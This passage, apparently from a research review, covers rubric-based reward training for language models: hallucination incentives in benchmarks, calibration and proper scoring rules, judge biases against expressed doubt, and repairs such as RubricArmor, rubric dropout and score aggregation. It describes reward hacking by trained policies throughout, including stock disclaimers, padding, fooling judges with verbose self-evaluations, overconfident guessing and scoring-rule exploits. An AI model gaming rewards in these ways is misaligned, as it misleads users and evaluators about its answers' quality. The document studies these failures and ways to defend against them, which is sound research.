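Such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can't use patterns in the text to work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else has $c = 0$, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

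Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point rubric. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Read literally, it puts an honest "I don't know" below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how WildBench's judges score such replies in practice, and the judges may give "I don't know" more points than the rubric implies.

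*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows the score if each wrong answer subtracted as many points as a right answer adds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
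| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of only 0.09 points per mistake would reverse the order. With the full penalty, both models score lower than a model that never answers.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric" (meaning a scoring rule, not a list of criteria). If a right answer earns 1 point and guessing should raise the expected score only when confidence exceeds $t$, the penalty must be $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is therefore 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

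Four leading models of late 2025 were tested this way. With a penalty of 1, just stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models could partly adjust. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty. They were overconfident and would have scored higher by never answering.

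In the same experiment, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its penalised score from 0.05 to 0.28, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected an improvement.

### Honest probabilities and stock phrases

A penalty affects whether a model makes a claim, but not how sure it sounds. With a threshold of 75%, the model has the same reason to assert a claim it is 76% sure of as one it is 99% sure of, and no reason to tell the user which is which. A proper scoring rule fixes this. It is a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating its honest probability, and the Brier score is one example. If a model believes that a claim has probability $p$ of being true but states $q$, the Brier score it should expect is

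$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the honest answer gives the lowest expected score. A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 90% and 0.30 if it says 100%.

Other sensible-looking formulas don't have this property. Suppose the reward is $q$ when the claim is true and $1-q$ when it is false. The model that is 70% sure then earns an average of 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

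A rubric usually covers confidence with a criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty". Suppose two hypothetical models each get 80 of 100 medical questions right. The first ends every answer with "but this isn't certain", while the second adds those words only when its confidence is low.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the warning | 100 | 25 |
| Share right, with the warning | 80% | 40% |
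| Share right, without the warning | – | 93% |
| Share of answers that meet the criterion | 100% | 25% |

A patient can use the second model's warning to decide when to get another opinion, but the first model's warning, which carries no information, earns four times as much credit. Policies seem to learn such phrases easily, as the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues did with safety disclaimers.

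### Does doubt lose marks?

A model can also lose points for a well-placed warning if the scorer marks down doubtful wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared a reward model's average scores for three kinds of wording. Plain statements scored 4.03, statements with a confident phrase 0.82, and statements with a doubtful phrase −1.86. The human raters also disliked doubt and showed no preference for certainty, which suggests that the reward model may have learned its bias against doubt from people.

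The bias toward confidence is clearer when confidence is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and attached a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

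AI judges have shown a similar bias even when given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Plain answer | With doubt added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
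| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

On a sample of 100 answers, human judges were almost as accurate when the wording expressed doubt (87.0%) as when it was plain (87.3%). This was true even though some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound close to a refusal and might give a judge some excuse for rejecting the answer.

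GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were worded with doubt (11.4% against 17.9%). If a rubric judge behaved the same way, expressing honest doubt would lose points whether or not the claim was true. For a 5-point claim with a 70% chance of being right, it would cut the expected credit from 3.5 points to about 2.8.

All these judges are now old, and larger ones were generally less affected, so the bias may have shrunk. It also may not be universal, since confident phrases had little effect on the process reward models that Shihab and colleagues tested. But the earlier studies found that added doubt had the largest effect, and Shihab and colleagues didn't test that.

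### Rewarding calibration directly

Researchers can train calibration directly with forecasting questions, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model read articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. The reward depended only on that probability and the outcome, and nobody graded the reasoning.

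One study compared five proper scoring rules as rewards and tested the results on 965 held-out questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both calibration error and the study's other measure.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
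| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, most sensitive at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every reward improved both the Brier score and the calibration error. A forecaster who gave 28.5% for every question, the share of these events that happened, would have a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.204. The drop in the Brier score is therefore better evidence that training helped.

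Even so, much of the improvement may be a simple correction. The researchers estimate that about 60% of the gain from the Brier and logarithmic rewards came from removing bias, meaning forecasts that were systematically too high or too low. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the starting model did. They may mostly have learned that the events in such questions usually don't happen, which is useful but different from understanding each question better.

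In theory all five rules reward honest forecasts equally, but they penalize errors differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the logarithmic penalty is twice what it would have been after a forecast of 10%, while the Brier penalty is only about a fifth higher. This may explain why logarithmic training gave the lowest calibration error. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three training runs each, the logarithmic reward did slightly better even on the Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). That difference is too small to matter, but the difference in calibration error was larger (0.043 against 0.066).

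The training method can also undermine a proper scoring rule, because standard GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and half the answers in a group say 0% and half say 20%, so all are equally far from the true probability. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% answers score better by 0.04. If it does, the 20% answers score better by 0.36. Over ten such events, the two come out even. But the division makes both gaps the same size, and since the 0% answers score better nine times in ten, training pushes the policy towards false certainty. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to keep the rewards on the scoring rule's own scale. A developer who adds a Brier term to a rubric reward and keeps standard GRPO would have this problem.

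When a model writes its own answer, the Brier score isn't a safe reward by itself, because a model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, cite work by Damani and others that brings calibration into the reward for reinforcement learning. One way to do this is to give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is

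$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model scores best when it gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right and reports that probability as its confidence. A deliberately wrong answer now earns nothing.

A simpler method is to give partial credit for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If abstaining earns 0.3 points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above 30%.

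Dai and colleagues leave the forecasting model unchanged and correct its probabilities afterwards. A small second model takes the question and the first forecast and produces a revised forecast. They trained it on about 7,800 resolved questions, using both the outcomes and human forecasters' predictions. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated than those of models trained specifically for forecasting. Like the other methods here, this method needs questions with known outcomes.

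### Calibration before and after rubric training

Researchers could test whether rubric training itself harms calibration by asking a policy for its confidence on questions with known answers, before and after training. None of the comparisons described so far measured calibration. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate correctness and four other qualities. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge checked the wording of uncertainty in the answers, but not whether the uncertainty was justified.

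Leng and colleagues compared calibration before and after training on a reward model. They report that ordinary training made calibration worse, but their published results are mixed. For Llama 3, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral, it rose in most comparisons, usually by very little.

A model's calibration error can fall even when its confidence doesn't. On primary-school maths problems solved step by step, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after training, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 98% before training and nearly 100% after, so its calibration improved only because more of its answers were right.

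Rubric training may worsen calibration by lowering accuracy. The smaller model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did slightly worse on medical exam questions after training, and an overconfident model that loses accuracy but stays just as confident becomes worse calibrated. But rubrics also reward disclaimers and words like "likely", which could lower stated confidence. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, and the answer could differ between the confidence a model's wording implies and the percentages it gives when asked.

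### Questions that never resolve

The Brier score can't be computed for questions whose answers nobody will ever learn, such as whether a patient would have recovered without an operation or whether a tax caused a recession. A developer can train a model on questions that do resolve and hope that its honesty carries over, but a rubric may be the only direct check on how confident the model sounds about these questions.

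A well-written rubric can score calibration better than a generic criterion like "acknowledges uncertainty" because it can specify which claim is uncertain. Suppose someone taking warfarin had a nosebleed after one dose of ibuprofen and asks whether the ibuprofen caused it. A doctor writing the rubric could give 5 points for saying that the cause is unclear and deduct 10 for presenting ibuprofen as the definite cause. A stock phrase about uncertainty at the end of the reply wouldn't earn the 5 points. The doctor could also deduct points for vagueness about the general danger of combining the two drugs, because the patient needs a firm answer on that.

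A rubric that checks whether the model sounds as sure as the doctor doesn't measure calibration. If the doctor is certain of a dose and the model only half remembers it, the rubric still rewards the model for stating it firmly.

The doctor's confidence may also be misplaced, and other people may not notice, as the raters in the forecasting tournament mostly didn't. Developers could test rubric writers by asking them for probabilities on similar questions that resolve, such as whether a scan will confirm a diagnosis. Writers with good Brier scores on those questions would be safer to copy on questions that never resolve.

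## Which repairs help, and how much?

Stronger judges, grouped criteria and proper scoring rules each address one fault of rubric training. Researchers have also tried to repair the rubrics, the training procedure and how developers report scores.

### Telling the best answers apart

Training pushes a policy hardest towards the answers with the highest scores, so a rubric's mistakes about those answers do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much. Rank the untrained model's answers by true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the rubric places at rank $u$. After training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the average true rank is

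$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect rubric raises the average rank from 0.50 to 0.90. A rubric that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers also raises it to about 0.90, but one that reverses the better half raises it to only 0.60.

The repair is to write criteria by comparing answers that are already very good. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the question, and a pool of answers from stronger models is scored with it. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two answers and adds criteria that separate them. The pool is scored again with the new rubric, and the cycle repeats. For one patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about confirming the diagnosis with urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned.

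Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics at several stages of refinement. The win rate is against a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
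| Initial draft | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs from various models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

The refined rubrics clearly helped, but some of the improvement came from the great answers themselves. A model that only imitated such answers won 25.8% of comparisons, more than the model trained on the initial rubric. Even the best rubrics picked the better of two strong answers less than half the time, though ties counted as errors, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing. In longer training runs, refinement delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

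The refinements may also worsen the usual imbalance. The most common kind of refinement, 16.7% of the total, required an answer to state something explicitly, while only 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions.

### Closing loopholes before training

A reply to the warfarin question could meet all five criteria and still tell the user to skip a dose. RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for replies like this before any training starts. It works in rounds:

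1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. The rubric judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric.
4. The rubric judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, the rubric requires only the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct continent.

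The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Grading with rubrics written directly from the question identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that contained them, accuracy was 71.7%. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric therefore helps much less than making it write a bad answer that passes the rubric.

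In one of the test collections, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The gains after training were smaller. For Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, rose from 40.0% to 42.4%. Rubrics written directly from the question had already raised it to 41.7%. The attacker's bad answers may also miss what a policy will try, because the attacker writes only a handful per question, while a policy in training writes thousands of answers and learns to repeat those that score well.

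### Adding criteria during training

A developer can instead add criteria during training, in response to what the policy does. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared the current policy's answers with an earlier version's at every training step. A language model looked at eight pairs per question, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into about eight extra criteria. Suppose a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gives points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility loses no points until someone notices the remark and writes a criterion against it.

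Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions with human-written rubrics and tested on AlpacaEval. The last column gives the estimated win rate if the competing answers were equally long.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
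| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the original policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |

After the correction for length, new criteria add only two to four points to human-written rubrics, although the improvement looks large in the middle column. Fixed requirements do almost as well. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test with known answers, the best version scored 38.1% against 36.2% for human-written rubrics alone, a difference of about four questions.

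Other projects also use rubrics that change during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses them to train an agent that searches the web and must attach a source to every non-trivial claim. It would be hard to list in advance everything such an agent might find. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the Korean company NAVER rewrites the rubric for each question in the last stage of its medical model's rubric training, using reference answers from several models and the policy's current answers.

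A simple repair is to add a fixed list of criteria that target known tricks. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) added such criteria after its policy learned to fool the judge with verbose evaluations of its own answers. The full method improved Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on a test where an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. But that method also included a specially trained judge and rubric writer, so the extra criteria can't be credited with the whole gain. A fixed list also can't cover tricks that nobody has seen yet.

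### Leaving criteria out at random

If a criterion offers points at every training step, a policy can learn a stock phrase that earns them. Rubric Dropout, from Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different Yang), makes those points unreliable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria at each step, while keeping at least three. It grades all answers to the question on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

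Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 6 points. The first leads by 1 point on each of six criteria, and the second leads by 6 points on a single criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both answers still lead by 3 points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is about 1.2 points for the first answer and 3 for the second, so an answer that depends on one trick gets a much noisier reward. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

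They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RubricHub questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The table gives the scores at the best point in training and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
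| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a model scoring 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none.

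The gains in medicine may be partly luck, since most settings had only one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had two runs with half the criteria ignored. The first scored 26.2, against 23.2 without dropout, but the second scored only 23.1. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be noise, though it also comes from a single run.

Random omission also works poorly when criteria repeat one another. RubricHub's rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood joint injury, has three criteria covering the same point, that the injury becomes rare in older children. If each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only one time in eight. Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and ignores whole groups. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter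 medical model, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9.

### Giving each quality an equal say

Random omission does not fix the imbalance in a rubric that gives 60 points to reasoning and 10 to communication. Suppose one answer scores 60% for reasoning and 50% for communication, and another scores 50% and 80%. The first wins by 41 points to 38, although it is much harder to read.

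Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA) compares the answers separately on each quality. Xia and colleagues apply it to their broad groups of criteria, such as communication style. For each group, they measure how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the average of all answers to the same question, then average these values with equal weights. In the example, each answer is one standard deviation ahead on one quality and one behind on the other, so they tie.

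They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three subjects. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

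The result on GPQA-Diamond is the most valuable because that test has known answers. FRDA also peaked higher than the weighted sum in every subject, so it did more than slow a decline. It helped least in medicine, where the groups already had more equal weights. Rubric training has also done the most harm in medicine, and a rising HealthBench score can hide that harm.

Averaging the groups' raw scores equally, without first measuring them in standard deviations, gave 64.8 on Arena-Hard, below the weighted sum. FRDA also risks giving minor criteria too much weight, since a group with one criterion about formatting counts as much as a group with ten facts. Answers still grew longer under FRDA, though more slowly, averaging 4,496 characters at the last step compared with 5,180 under the weighted sum.

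FRDA can't balance a quality that the rubric leaves out. For this, Xia and colleagues propose Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), which adds the score of a reward model trained on people's preferences. It first removes the part of that score that the rubric already predicts:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{v - \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the preference score, $\mathbf{d}$ lists the rubric's group scores, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds the weights that best predict $v$ from $\mathbf{d}$, and $\tau$ rescales the result. The average includes the remainder as one more quality.

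On Arena-Hard, RSDC averaged 79.6 late in training. But the preference score alone reached 77.1, nearly ten points more than the rubric alone, and adding the two rewards gave 78.1. So in chat, the rubric added little to what the older kind of reward model already provided. Arena-Hard somewhat favours the preference score, because it also measures which answer a judge prefers. The remainder may also contain the reward model's bias toward length or confident wording, since a rubric seldom accounts for those. Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat because suitable preference models for science and medicine weren't readily available.

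To protect medical knowledge during rubric training, NAVER's team trained three specialist models on questions with known answers and a fourth on consultations graded by rubric, then trained a single model to learn from all four. Its score on HealthBench's hard questions rose from 23.0 to 41.9 without a loss on any of four multiple-choice tests. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on consultations, scores on two of those tests fell, even with multiple-choice questions mixed into the training. This repair protects knowledge that can be checked against known answers, but consultations are still graded by rubric.

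### Adjusting the score for length

In the AlpacaEval results above, human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points, but this gain disappeared after correcting for length.

HealthBench Professional corrects its score for answer length. A simple correction of this kind might subtract 2 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. A 6,000-character answer with 66 points would then drop to 58, below a 2,000-character answer with 60. *InclusionMed* describes clipping only the final average, which keeps the whole penalty. If two adjusted scores are −10 and 50, their average is 20, but raising the negative score to zero first would make it 25.

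Adjusting scores for answer length takes little effort and needs no new training. Without this adjustment, a reader can't tell how much of a gain came from longer answers. This problem affects KMed-31B's headline HealthBench scores, which the model's report clearly labels as unadjusted.

A length adjustment penalizes useful words and padding equally, so a necessary warning lowers the score as much as a fourth recommendation of the same antihistamine. It also doesn't fix bad answers, since shortening rubric-trained answers has barely improved them.

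### The self-internalization gap

Several of these repairs delay the point at which more training makes answers worse, so a developer still needs to know when to stop. The training judge's score is no help if it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. The idea is to check whether the policy has absorbed what the rubric asks for. At each checkpoint:

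1. Show the policy a question together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).
3. Remove the rubric and calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers given only the question.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second, and average over 300 questions.

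In symbols, for $N$ answers $o$ to questions $x$ with rubrics $C$,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. If the second probability later rises to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. The policy now tends to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

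In the four main training runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off can easily have a high correlation, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judges, both peaks came midway through training, while the training judge's score was still rising at or near the end.

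An error of 100 steps can still hurt quality. In the science run without dropout, quality fell by 21.5 points over roughly 400 steps, so stopping 100 steps late might have lowered it by about 5 points. Nobody has reported the gap for that run, but stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did.

A more serious limitation is that the gap can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, yet judges who didn't see the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The method also requires the policy's probabilities, which outside graders often can't access.

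### An audit that a grader could run

A hospital deciding whether a rubric-trained model is really better than the one it replaces could check for most of the known faults with five checks. Each check has a gap that another can partly fill.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit answers and watch the score | Points for padding, or no loss when key advice disappears | Tricks that nobody thought to try |
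| Keep some criteria out of training | Gains limited to the criteria that earned reward | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Compare answers without the rubric | Faults that the rubric leaves out | The judges' own biases, such as a taste for length |
| Re-grade with judges from another model family | Points that only the training judge would give | Mistakes that the judges share, and faults in the rubric |
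| Check a sample against known outcomes | Wrong answers that every judge accepts | Quality on questions with no known outcome |

**Editing answers.** This check takes the least effort, and it works before any training. The grader can rerun the edit test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* on a few hundred answers, deleting the key recommendation, adding loosely related terms or changing only the wording. The reworded version shows how much the score changes when the content doesn't. If deleting the recommendation changes the score no more than rewording does, the rubric doesn't reward the policy for keeping it. An attacker like RubricArmor's can generate edits that a person wouldn't think of. Even if a rubric does badly on this test, training with it can still improve answers, as it did on writing tasks.

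A grader who holds out criteria from training should hold out whole groups of related ones, because a random selection may leave near-copies in training. When Yang and colleagues randomly ignored half the criteria in a small sample of science questions, verdicts on an ignored criterion had an average correlation of 0.41 with those on the closest remaining criterion. The grader could instead ask someone who hasn't seen the rubric to write new criteria. Some of these should cover what an answer ought to leave out, because if they all ask for more content, a padded answer will pass them too.

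When judges compare answers without the rubric, they should see each pair in both orders and shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Changing the judges' instructions can reverse the result, so the grader should settle on the instructions in advance and also report results for a second version. In some pairs, the two answers should be similar in length, so that a preference for short or long answers can't decide every comparison. For medical advice, at least some of the judges should be doctors.

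**Re-grading.** Comparing two judges' scores only at the end of training is hard to interpret, because the second judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole score curve up or down but can't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. The grader should re-grade answers from several stages of training and look for the point where the two judges' scores start to diverge. Their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for a few hundred answers every so often but not for every answer in training. If the second judge's score also keeps rising while the comparison without the rubric gets worse, the problem is probably the rubric, not the training judge.

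**Checking outcomes.** The grader needs a large sample of questions as close as possible to the real task, such as past cases where a later test settled the diagnosis. An accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of almost 7 percentage points when measured on 200 cases, and still about 3 on 1,000. Giving both models the same cases helps because the grader can then count the cases that only one of them got right. Asking each model for its confidence and calculating a Brier score takes little extra work and can expose a loss of calibration, which none of the other four checks measures.
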